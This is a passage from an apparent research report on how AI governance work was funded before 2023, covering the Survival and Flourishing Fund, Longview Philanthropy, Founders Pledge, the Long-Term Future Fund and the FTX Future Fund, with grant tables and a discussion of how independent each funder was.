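The result also depends on how much the funder trusts Ben and Ana. If it let Ben allocate $300,000 and Ana $100,000, Ben would spend his whole share on the lab, because he rates the lab's third $100,000 at 5 points and the conference at only 4. The institute would get Ana's $100,000.

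The fund designed the process this way to favour grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everyone finds acceptable. That should help an unfashionable subject, and research on governing transformative AI was unfashionable in 2019. But it also lets one enthusiastic recommender fund a project that the others think is harmful.

The fund tried several ways to handle such disagreements. According to its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), any recommender could veto a grant's appearance on the official list. The veto was weak because the funder could still make the grant privately. The recommenders voted unanimously to drop the veto in the next round, according to the *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), but the two announcements after that describe it again. By 2022 the fund had replaced it with an asterisk beside any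 grant a recommender wanted to publicly disown. In the first 2022 round, only a $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center has an asterisk.

The fund also added a faster route to funding. Its *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) invited early applicants to ask for a "speculation grant", an advance of up to $200,000 from each person who approved it. If the recommenders later chose a smaller sum, the applicant kept the advance. The Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group on China and technology policy, received a $13,645 advance, although the recommenders settled on $10,000.

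### The rounds from 2019 to 2022

The fund published recommendations for seven rounds before 2023. They came to $45.1 million for all causes together.

| Round | All causes ($ thousand) | Mainly AI governance ($ thousand) | With AI strategy and long-term policy ($ thousand) | Share of round on the wider count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 2,010 | 100 | 310 | 15% |
| First half of 2020 | 1,820 | 160 | 360 | 20% |
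| Second half of 2020 | 3,605 | 111 | 320 | 9% |
| First half of 2021 | 9,756 | 270 | 2,173 | 22% |
| Second half of 2021 | 9,609 | 708 | 1,593 | 17% |
| First half of 2022 | 8,723 | 0 | 1,304 | 15% |
| Second half of 2022 | 9,553 | 395 | 1,056 | 11% |
| Total | 45,076 | 1,744 | 7,116 | 16% |

These are sums of the published amounts, using the speculation grant instead of the recommendation wherever the grant was larger. They are recommendations, and the fund warned that some might never be paid. The records are also inconsistent in places. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), for example, lists $200,000 for Longview Philanthropy, while the fund's home page lists $150,000.

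Nearly all the grants were for "general support", so a grant's stated purpose rarely shows whether it paid for governance work. The only practical method is to classify the organisations that received the grants, and fourteen of them seem to belong in one of the two governance columns.

| Recipient | Main work | Total, 2019–2022 | Mainly AI governance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpenglow | Advice to the British government on extreme risks | $2,806,000 | No |
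| AI Impacts | Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and what will follow | $1,009,000 | No |
| GovAI | Research on AI governance | $608,000 | Yes |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Analysis of catastrophic risks, including AI | $442,000 | No |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Long-term policy at the United Nations | $381,000 | No |
| Legal Priorities Project | Legal research on long-term risks | $380,000 | No |
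| The Future Society | AI policy | $331,000 | Yes |
| Modeling Cooperation | Models of competition between AI developers | $290,000 | Yes |
| Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart | Research on AI governance with GovAI | $253,000 | Yes |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | Long-term policy in the British Parliament | $251,000 | No |
| SaferAI | Standards and risk management for AI | $214,000 | Yes |
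| Project AI Clarity | AI strategy | $103,000 | No |
| Research on AI & International Relations | International politics of AI | $34,000 | Yes |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | China and technology policy | $14,000 | Yes |

Alpenglow, which renamed itself the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, received 39 per cent of the wider total. It received between $885,000 and $1,013,000 in each of three consecutive rounds, and no other recipient in the table got as much as $600,000 in a single round. Its staff worked on pandemics as well as AI, so some of this money did not fund work on AI governance.

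Organisations that worked mainly on AI governance received $1.7 million in four years, or 4 per cent of the money. The clearest example is a grant for Trager and Barnhart, two political scientists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) describes the grant's purpose as their "work... on AI governance in collaboration with GovAI", and lists $265,000 for the Legal Priorities Project in the same round. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists GovAI's largest award, $591,000.

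The money for this group then stopped for one round, as none of the 32 grants the fund recommended in the first half of 2022 went to an organisation that worked mainly on AI governance. The largest, $1.27 million, went to Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Others were for prediction markets, vaccine research and charter cities, which are new towns with their own laws (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). Perhaps few governance groups applied that spring, when the FTX Future Fund was also offering money, but this is only a guess because the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not publish rejected applications.

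The table leaves out general centres on existential risk, because most of their work was on other subjects or on technical safety. FHI received $743,000 from these rounds, the Future of Life Institute $510,000, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative $472,000 and CSER $272,000. Counting all of these grants as governance funding would raise the governance total to about $9.1 million, or 20 per cent of the money, which is a generous upper limit.

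The two institutions Tallinn had helped to found got about $780,000 between them, less than 2 per cent of the total, so he did not use the fund mainly to support them.

### The comparison with McAleese's figures

At most about $23 million of the $53 million that McAleese counts for AI safety dates from before 2023. The fund's rounds totalled $45.1 million in those years, so by his count no more than about half went to AI safety. The rest went to many other causes. For example, the largest recipient in the first round was the Longevity Research Institute, which studied ageing and got $300,000.

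Tallinn's median grant through the fund is $100,000. The fourteen governance recipients won 32 awards (counting a joint award from several donors once), with a median of about $102,000, enough to pay for one researcher for a year and perhaps some travel. Many of the groups also had to reapply every round, since a grant in the spring didn't guarantee another in the autumn. The Future Society received $50,000, $160,000 and $37,000 in the first three rounds, then nothing until it got $84,000 in late 2022.

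The fund's $7.1 million on the wider count is much less than Open Philanthropy gave CSET, but more than twice the roughly $2.7 million that Open Philanthropy gave Dafoe's group and the Wilson Center. Open Philanthropy made other governance grants too, so Tallinn may not have been the larger donor outside CSET, but he was an important one for small organisations.

### How independent the money was

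Tallinn supplied about 97 per cent of the $45.1 million, if the money that reached the fund through BERI counts as his. Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar, gave about $1 million, and the Casey and Family Foundation gave $500,000 to one recipient. None of the published grants before 2023 came from Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz, so the fund was almost entirely independent of them financially.

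The fund's recipients overlapped with Open Philanthropy's. GovAI had grown with Open Philanthropy's grants, and the fund became another large supporter, giving it $608,000 as it was leaving Oxford University to become an independent non-profit. Open Philanthropy also supported AI Impacts, FHI, the Future of Life Institute and 80,000 Hours. In 2021 Tallinn gave $2.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled it with Open Philanthropy's money and chose its own grants.

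Some of the smaller policy groups probably relied more on Tallinn. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, run by Seth Baum, won grants in five of the seven rounds, the most of any governance recipient. Baum had also won a grant in the 2015 competition, so over the years his work depended on several donors largely outside government and academic funding.

The people who chose the grants came from the same small community as the recipients. The fund named 14 recommenders in six of the rounds. Most had worked in software, mathematics or technical AI research, and none had made a career chiefly in law or government. This may help explain why governance got so little. But other recommenders stayed anonymous, including four of the six in late 2020, and one of them could have been a policy specialist.

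Oliver Habryka was a recommender in each of the first five rounds. He ran LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, and helped choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, which later ran the forum, received $2.4 million in three of those rounds, more than all the groups working mainly on AI governance together received in seven rounds. Katja Grace was a recommender in early 2021, when AI Impacts, which she led, received $303,000.

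Neither of them necessarily voted for their own organisation, since the other recommenders may have provided all of that support. The announcements don't explain how the fund handled conflicts of interest. Still, an applicant whom Habryka found unconvincing might have faced him at two funders, and a table of donors would not show that dependence.

The fund's 2024 round showed more clearly how much the choice of recommenders matters, because three panels could each assess the same eligible applications. The main panel recommended $1,037,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, while the freedom panel recommended $8,000 and the fairness panel $10,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The fairness panel recommended $326,000 for an AI governance lab at Brown University, and the other two recommended nothing for it.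 Some disagreement was likely because the panels had different themes, but a hundredfold gap suggests that a governance group's income before 2023 could also have depended heavily on who happened to be on the panel.

Besides the final adjustments, Tallinn influenced the choices by setting the weights on the recommenders and publishing his priorities. An announcement of the second 2021 round, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), referred applicants to them. Recommenders could go outside his priorities, and the fund says they sometimes do. The grants for charter cities and ageing research suggest that neither Tallinn nor the recommenders treated AI as the only thing that mattered.

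When a reader asked about the possible misuse of a project, Tallinn replied that negative side effects were a "potential expected value spoiler for pretty much all longtermist interventions", because such projects aim for results several steps down the line, where a good plan can easily turn out badly. Muehlhauser had the same worry when he looked for governance grants for Open Philanthropy to make. This made Tallinn less likely to fund projects that Open Philanthropy had refused because they might do harm.

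In May 2021 Tallinn led the first large funding round of Anthropic, an AI company focused on safety, and Moskovitz also invested. Both men could gain financially from an industry whose regulation their grantees studied. The published grants show no sign that this changed what Tallinn funded, but a group that wanted to argue for stopping frontier AI development altogether might reasonably have preferred a funder without such a stake.

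Tallinn's giving has grown considerably since. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that he funded $51 million of grants in 2024, the last year of his pledge. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* puts the total distributed through the fund since 2019 at more than $152 million. The fund expects its 2026 main round to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice its highest estimate, and Moskovitz is now paying for many of the grants alongside Tallinn.

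## Donor advisers and pooled funds: Longview, Founders Pledge and the Long-Term Future Fund

Tallinn could afford to have a grant process built around his own giving. Most people who sell a company or earn a large salary have neither the time nor the contacts to judge a group that studies AI treaties, so some of them give through an intermediary. The intermediary finds donors, looks for projects and investigates them, then either recommends grants to the donors or makes grants from money they have already given.

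The usual argument for this arrangement is that donors acting alone mostly hear about organisations with communications staff, which tend to need the next donation least. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) makes this argument and adds that a fund can compare thousands of applications and spread the cost of checks and payments over many grants.

### Advised money and pooled money

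When an adviser recommends a grant, the money stays with the donor until it goes to the recipient. The donor can refuse, change the amount or ask to stay anonymous. The adviser owns only its operating budget, though it may report a much larger figure as money "moved" or "directed". That figure totals the gifts that followed its advice, including any the donors would have made anyway.

Donors to a pooled fund give up that control. The charity that runs the fund owns the money and its managers choose the recipients, but they must spend it on the purpose it was given for. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund took this duty quite far when they closed it in 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF*, they believed donors had trusted them personally, so they planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining balance in a grant round they would take part in. The rest went to a successor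 fund with a new team.

Advised gifts are as easy to count twice as regranted money. If an adviser persuades a donor to give GovAI $100,000, the donor and the adviser may both report it, and anyone who adds their totals counts it twice.

### Longview Philanthropy

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in London in 2018 under the name Effective Giving UK. It advises wealthy donors free of charge, so it needs outside funding to pay its staff. EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* lists Open Philanthropy, Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert among its funders. They paid for Longview's operations but did not necessarily take its advice on their own grants.

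Once a donor approves a recommendation, Longview checks how the recipient is governed and whether it has registered with the right regulator. The money then usually comes from the donor's own foundation or donor-advised fund. Longview's name doesn't have to appear on the payment, which is one reason its early grants are hard to trace.

In early 2022 Longview had three core areas: existential risk, institutions for future generations, and global priorities research (the study of which problems matter most). It had started a nuclear security programme in December 2021, to which Open Philanthropy gave $500,000. By July 2022 Longview had also received $15 million from the FTX Future Fund, according to the EA Forum page. It probably spent only part of that money on AI, because it covered so many subjects.

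Open Philanthropy lists one grant to Longview that was clearly for AI governance, $770,076 for AI policy development at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The list appears to run from newest to oldest and places this grant above one for a 2023 event, so it was probably made after 2022.

Longview appears to have moved little money before 2023, judging by its later figures. It directed $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, bringing its running total to $89 million. If both figures cover the same kind of grants, its grants up to the end of 2024 came to less than $29 million. "More than twice" usually means not much more than twice, so the 2024 figure was probably about $25 million. That would leave only a few million dollars for all the earlier years, of which governance would have received some fraction.

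Longview's own budget also grew late. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.0 million in general support in December 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records another $15.2 million for operating costs. That much core funding allows an adviser to employ AI policy specialists, but Longview did not have it in 2021.

In 2022 Longview partnered with Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10 per cent of their income to charity, to open a pooled fund to the public. It was called the Longtermism Fund and later renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can's members gave $22.7 million in 2021, but by McAleese's estimate only about a tenth of that went to longtermist charities of any kind, so the new fund could not expect much money from them at first. Longview had no dedicated AI fund until December 2024. According to Longview Philanthropy's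 *Frontier AI Fund*, it then started a private one, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

### Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge, a London charity launched in 2015, looks for donors before they are rich. Each member makes a legally binding promise to give away a percentage of their personal proceeds when they sell their shares, as CharityJob's *About Founders Pledge* explains. The minimum was 2 per cent when Open Philanthropy first supported the charity. At that rate, a founder who owned a fifth of a company that sold for $50 million would receive $10 million and owe $200,000. The founder would owe nothing if the company failed.

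Founders Pledge members can give to any non-profit they like, and can put the money in a donor-advised fund while they decide. The organisation offers research and advice but can't make members follow it. Much less money goes to grants its research team recommended than members pledge.

| Founders Pledge, 2015 to 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged by members | over $8 billion |
| Donated by members to the charitable sector | $839 million |
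| Granted to charities and funds | $284 million |
| Granted to charities and funds that Founders Pledge recommended | $66 million |

The first figure comes from Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge General Fund* and the others from Founders Pledge's *2022 Impact Report*. The recommended charities received less than 1 per cent of the money pledged, mainly because most pledges were not yet due and some never would be. They also received less than a quarter of the money granted. In 2022 Founders Pledge gave tailored advice to 136 of its 1,767 members, who followed 60 per cent of the recommendations. That year's grants covered 37 cause areas.

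Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary* (2019) recommended five projects to members who cared about future generations. Only one, the Georgetown think tank CSET, was devoted mainly to policy on AI and other emerging technology. Another, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, mostly does technical research. Two others worked on biosecurity and one on forecasting. Founders Pledge described work on AI governance as in its early stages and suggested research on the coordination problems that transformative AI would raise.

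Founders Pledge's assessment of CSET was not very independent of Open Philanthropy's. Founders Pledge thanked current and former Open Philanthropy staff for background research it used to choose the five, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy also funded it. In *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Founders Pledge acknowledged that it was uncertain how much of the think tank's remaining funding gap others would fill, which would affect the value of a member's gift. Open Philanthropy had just given CSET its $55 million founding grant, and a founder's gift of $50,000 would have added less than 0.1 per cent to that.

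The research may have done more to interest new people in the subject than to produce new findings. *New Founders Pledge report on existential risk*, a post announcing the full report, said that little in the report was new apart from some material on climate change. But it suggested that the report might help explain existential risk to people new to the idea, and reported "quite a high level of interest" among members.

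How much money followed is mostly unknown. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* says its list is incomplete, partly because of confidentiality, so it can't show how much members gave to CSET.

The clearest sum is the $1.86 million Founders Pledge gave in 2022 to launch the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The lab studies existential threats from new military technology, and Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* lists AI among the risks the funder hoped to reduce. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, from the same year, concluded that AI-enabled warfare was "under-studied and under-funded". That category included the systems that warn governments of an incoming attack, where a mistake could start a nuclear war.

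This grant was slightly larger than the $1.7 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended between 2019 and 2022 for groups working mainly on AI governance. Only part of the lab's work concerned AI, and a smaller part concerned transformative AI. Still, Founders Pledge helped to create a new research group with this grant, whereas its recommendation of CSET had directed donors to an organisation that already had tens of millions of dollars.

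Open Philanthropy paid for much of Founders Pledge's staff and overheads. It recommended $1.03 million in 2016, and its *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* records another $5.22 million over three years. Further grants in 2020 and 2021 brought the total before 2023 to about $8.8 million. By 2022, the charity's backers also included Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt. The members' gifts came from selling their own companies, so the grants they funded count as new money even though Open Philanthropy helped pay for the advice.

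Founders Pledge announced a pooled fund for catastrophic risks on 26 October 2022, which left two months for grants before 2023. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (Ruhl, 2022) included transformative AI in the fund's scope, alongside great-power war and nuclear weapons. The fund was still small in 2025, when it granted $1.67 million across all its subjects, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report*.

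### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund existed for people whose requests were too small for most of these funders, such as a researcher who wanted six months' pay to write about AI governance. The Centre for Effective Altruism started it in 2017 as one of four pooled funds, now known together as EA Funds. The Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

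The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on part-time managers who spent most of their working time on research or on running organisations in the field. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the reasoning was that people doing the work would be good judges of others who wanted to do it.

The Long-Term Future Fund's total spending is hard to establish. McAleese put it at about $20 million since 2017, half of it related to AI safety, but the fund's own figures for just three years add up to nearly that total.

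| Year | Grants for all causes |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.4m |
| 2021 | $4.7m |
| 2022 | about $10m |

The 2020 figure is from EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), and the 2021 figure is the sum of that year's three grant reports. The 2022 figure is from a comment by Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, under *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). The three years total about $16 million, not counting 2017 to 2019. McAleese counted another $6.7 million for 2023, so his figure of $20 million is probably too low. When the fund closed, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* put the lifetime total at just under $35 million over more than 820 grants, which fits the yearly figures better. If half the money went to AI, AI projects received roughly $8 million from 2020 to 2022.

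Governance got a minority of that. The managers made fewer grants for policy than for technical work, and one of them later explained that they received few applications. People interested in policy could often get a job at an existing organisation, which suited many of them better than working alone. The law was another obstacle, because a pooled fund belongs to a charity that is responsible for each grant. According to *Closing the LTFF*, grants for work close to policy and advocacy were among those that took disproportionate time and created legal risk.

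One of the larger governance grants went to Noemi Dreksler in October 2021. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Noemi Dreksler* records $231,608 for surveys of public and expert opinion on AI. She had worked on such surveys at GovAI, and her collaborators included Allan Dafoe. Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2021* (2021) shows that the fund had also supported a new AI governance non-profit that July. So at least some of the fund's governance money went to people whom Open Philanthropy and Tallinn already supported.

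Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *December 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 54 per cent of applications, excluding those it had rejected at first glance. The Future of Life Institute had accepted about one in eight in 2015. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a shortage of suitable proposals limited the fund in 2021 at least as much as a shortage of money.

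### A separate fund with shared money

In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund got about 40 per cent of its income from Open Philanthropy, about half from direct donations and the rest from other institutions. If the year's $10 million of grants came from these sources in the same proportions, a table that listed the fund beside Open Philanthropy would count $4 million twice. If the table also listed the other institutions, it would count another $1 million twice, and the fund would add only $5 million to the total.

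Tallinn's money could appear twice in the same way. In their report *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues said they had received $675,000 from him through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, equal to more than two-thirds of the $982,000 in grants they reported.

In February 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7.8 million over two years to the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund for effective altruism projects. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* lists the grant under growing the community of people who work on the long-run future. A search of Open Philanthropy's AI grants alone would therefore miss it, even though some of the money paid for AI research.

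The two funders also shared staff. Asya Bergal became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later, so an Open Philanthropy employee chaired the separate committee that gave rejected applicants a second chance. She worked for the fund as a volunteer. Her supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Parikh. In the year before August 2023, Open Philanthropy also covered EA Funds' entire operating budget, which Parikh estimated at about $700,000 a year.

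However, there is good evidence that the fund found small projects that Open Philanthropy would have missed. Zabel wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* that the two sister funds had supported projects which Open Philanthropy often thought valuable but "didn't encounter ourselves". This is weaker evidence that the fund would have backed a project Open Philanthropy disliked, and a researcher with an unpopular idea about governance needed a funder willing to do that.

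Parikh and Open Philanthropy tried to separate the Long-Term Future Fund from Open Philanthropy in 2023, after the FTX Future Fund's collapse left applicants with fewer funders. They hoped people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy if it was less dominant. The fund's chair agreed to step down, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with an offer to add $2 for every $1 other donors gave, up to $3.5 million over six months.

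The offer could raise Open Philanthropy's share of the money. Parikh expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which Open Philanthropy would match with $240,000, or two-thirds of the combined amount. But the fund became less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of it, because other donors now decided how much Open Philanthropy paid. By December 2023, those donors had given enough to use up the whole match.

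### Why a new donor could matter more than the sum

For a group that hopes to influence governments, it matters who its donors are as well as how much they give. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that a group working on European policy benefits from recognisably European funders, and a conservative group from conservative ones. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees also did not want to get most of their income from a single source. A grantee that limits Open Philanthropy to half of its income has to raise a dollar elsewhere for every dollar it accepts from Open Philanthropy.

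On this reasoning, a $200,000 gift from a software entrepreneur through Founders Pledge or Longview could have been worth $400,000 to a governance group. The same sum from the Long-Term Future Fund was less useful, since Open Philanthropy had supplied a large part of that money. Anonymous gifts could help a group balance its accounts, but they could not reassure a politician who wondered whether one billionaire was behind the group, because the politician would not have known about them.

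Anonymity also limits what anyone can now find out. American private foundations list their grants in public tax filings, but need not mention who advised them. The charity that hosts a donor-advised fund lists recipients without linking them to individual donors. The Long-Term Future Fund also referred some proposals to private funders, including four grants worth $230,000 in 2021 that its own totals exclude. From the middle of that year, its grantees could opt out of public reports.

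Counting these hidden gifts probably wouldn't change which funder was the largest. Founders Pledge members gave $66 million to recommended charities and funds in all causes up to the end of 2022, and Longview probably moved less than $29 million to AI up to the end of 2024. Even if all of this money had gone to governance, the total would have been about $95 million, less than the roughly $104.7 million Open Philanthropy gave to Dafoe's group, the Wilson Center and CSET alone.

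## The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was less than six months old when it gave Longview $15 million in 2022. It had opened on 28 February and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, or as much as $1 billion if it found enough good projects. Even the lower figure was about what Open Philanthropy had given CSET since 2019, though the fund had many other causes to support.

The money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. He had decided at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it away. Three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made large contributions, according to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, initially ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped found effective altruism.

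The Future Fund's areas of interest included the safe development of AI, biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. It was especially keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That did not suit governance research well, because most groups in the field apart from CSET could have run for a long time on $1 million.

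### Three routes to a grant

The fund's main aim for 2022 was to test ways of giving that could work at very large scale. It began with an open call that gave applicants three weeks to apply. More than 1,700 people and groups applied and 69 received funding, or 4 per cent, though the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that proposals squarely within its priorities succeeded much more often. Initial reviewers scored each application out of ten. About a fifth scored six or more, and the fund backed 18 per cent of those, or roughly 61 grants. It funded very few applications that scored below six.

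Universities had extra trouble because the fund capped their overhead at 10 per cent, a rule it copied from Open Philanthropy. Several administrators commented on the launch announcement to ask for the foundation's address and legal status. One from the University of California, Irvine, could not confirm that the FTX Foundation was a tax-exempt charity. Without proof, the university would have to charge its full overhead rate, which the fund did not allow.

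The second route was regranting through individuals. The fund gave each "regrantor" a budget to spend on its behalf. The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first group of 21 people. By early April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Regrantors sent promising projects to the staff, who looked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually replied within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the payment depended on whether the staff later funded the same projects.

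Regranting could work very quickly. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, before his offer from a law firm expired. A regrantor could have done the same for a lawyer interested in AI treaties, but the fund did not publish a list of regrantors, so the lawyer would first have had to come to a regrantor's attention.

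Staff also chose grants themselves, and these were the largest. Besides the $15 million for Longview, they gave about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and invested $10 million in HelixNano, a company working on a Covid vaccine.

| Route | Grants and investments by mid-2022 | Total | For AI | AI's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31m | $11m (60 grants) | 35% |
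| Open call | 69 | $27m | $5m (15 grants) | 19% |
| Staff | 25 | $73m | $5m (1 grant) | 7% |
| All | 262 | $132m | $20m (76 grants) | 15% |

The amounts come from the fund's June update, which rounded them, so they don't add up exactly. Part-time regrantors allocated more than half of the AI money. The staff controlled most of the fund's spending but made only one grant in that category.

### Technical and governance grants

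The same update names nine grants for AI safety or AI policy.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | A research assistant built on a language model | $5,000,000 | Technical |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | Theory of AI alignment | $1,500,000 | Technical |
| Federation of American Scientists | Research on AI policy and skilled immigration | $1,000,000 | Partly governance |
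| ML Safety Scholars | A summer course in technical safety | up to $490,000 | Technical |
| AI Impacts | A new survey of experts on when AI will exceed human performance | up to $250,000 | Strategy |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Prizes for detecting hidden behaviour in neural networks | $50,000 | Technical |
| Andi Peng | Research on AI alignment | $42,600 | Technical |
| Thomas Kwa | Research on AI safety | $37,500 | Technical |
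| Adversarial Robustness Prizes | Prizes for papers on making computer vision harder to fool | $30,000 | Technical |

Governance and strategy account for $1.25 million of the $8.4 million in the table, or 15 per cent. If half of the federation's grant went to immigration, the share falls to 9 per cent. The fund may have classified that grant as economic growth, since skilled immigration also fits that category.

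Nine examples chosen by the fund are a poor sample of 76 grants, and the update does not name the one AI grant that staff made, which was worth about $5 million. The fund's public grant lists, which survive in the Internet Archive, also have gaps. A reader of the launch post noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship was on the website on 31 August but later disappeared. Another grant was on the main list but missing from both of the lists that sorted grants by route.

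McAleese gave two figures for the fund's AI safety grants. The first, about $20 million from February to June, matches the fund's own count in June. He estimated the second, about $32 million from February to August, from the fund's grant database. Some of the grants made after June were probably already in preparation, because in June the fund expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, across all its causes.

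However, $12 million is a lot to add in such a short time. The fund had awarded $160 million in all by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022), $28 million more than in June, so AI would account for at least 43 per cent of the summer's awards, compared with 15 per cent of the earlier ones. Either AI became much more important to the fund over the summer, or McAleese counted some projects as AI safety that the fund had put in other categories, such as effective altruism.

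If governance and strategy got 9 to 15 per cent of $32 million, their share was $3 million to $5 million, though this is a guess. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $7.1 million for a similar range of work over four years, so the FTX Future Fund may have promised about half as much in under six months.

*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a much larger total from *The New York Times*, which counted more than $530 million that FTX and its executives had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. Of that, $500 million went to one company, Anthropic. The Future Fund's part was $30 million earmarked for AI safety, close to McAleese's second figure.

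All these totals include money that was promised but may not have been paid. Some awards were for "up to" a given amount, and a three-year grant might have been paid in stages. McAleese warned that his $32 million figure could be too high if the fund never paid many of the grants. The amount that governance researchers received and kept is unknown, but it must be less than they were promised.

### How much of a rival it was

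For about nine months, researchers whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could approach the Future Fund, which had comparable ambitions. The two funders were financially separate, but Beckstead had learned much of his grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, and his team thanked colleagues there for help it had relied on "extensively". The team also thought that the best grants its staff chose would largely have been funded elsewhere.

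Many recipients were familiar too, among them AI Impacts, Longview and Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $2 million.

The open call was meant to reach people outside this circle. Beckstead's team hoped that technology founders who had read about existential risk would propose new projects. Few did, and most of the good applications came from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the effective altruism community. Others may have been interested but lacked the time to apply or didn't hear about the call. Readers of the update pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to design a new project. One of them followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and still didn't hear about the fund until mid-April, after the deadline. An established professor of international relations could easily have missed it too, and the fund did not plan to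 hold another call in the next few months.

Regranting did better at finding new projects. The staff thought they would not have known about most of the grants otherwise, though they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of them, by value, themselves. That suggests regrantors did more to find projects than to change the standard for funding them. A governance project that the staff would have found unconvincing could still get a regrant, but its chances were not very good.

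The fund had plenty of money for people it knew about. It had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors and recommenders to use by October, and by mid-June they had used about $31 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants. Some were probably busy, since regranting was part-time work, but the unspent budgets suggest that the fund, like the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, was short of people and projects it wanted to support.

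The fund's application criteria may also have put governance researchers at a disadvantage. One of its most common complaints was that proposals were too vague or "not action-oriented enough", and it preferred prototypes to abstract descriptions. Those criteria are reasonable for a project like a forecasting website, but a scholar studying whether countries could verify an agreement on AI has no prototype to show and may not know what action to recommend until the research is finished.

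### The bankruptcy and the grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the day after the Future Fund's team resigned. Fortune (2022) quoted the team's open letter, which said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Any grantee who had hired someone because of a promised grant now had to pay the salary without it.

Grantees who had already been paid worried that they might have to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets the estate, which gathers what is left for the creditors, try to recover certain payments made in the 90 days before the filing. The estate can also challenge some gifts made up to two years before the filing, if the giver was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two years. A grantee who received a demand could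 repay the money, fight the claim in court or negotiate a settlement.

The federation's $1 million was meant to support a researcher and an assistant for three years. If the fund was paying in yearly instalments, about two-thirds was still to come, and the estate might also have tried to reclaim the first instalment. AI Impacts had a simpler problem, because once it had spent its grant on a survey, it could return the money only by finding it elsewhere.

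The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a technical group, was in a much stronger position. It had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside until it could see how to return it responsibly. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that the decision was easy because ARC had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Small governance groups with one or two donors may not have had that choice, even if they agreed that the money belonged to the customers or creditors.

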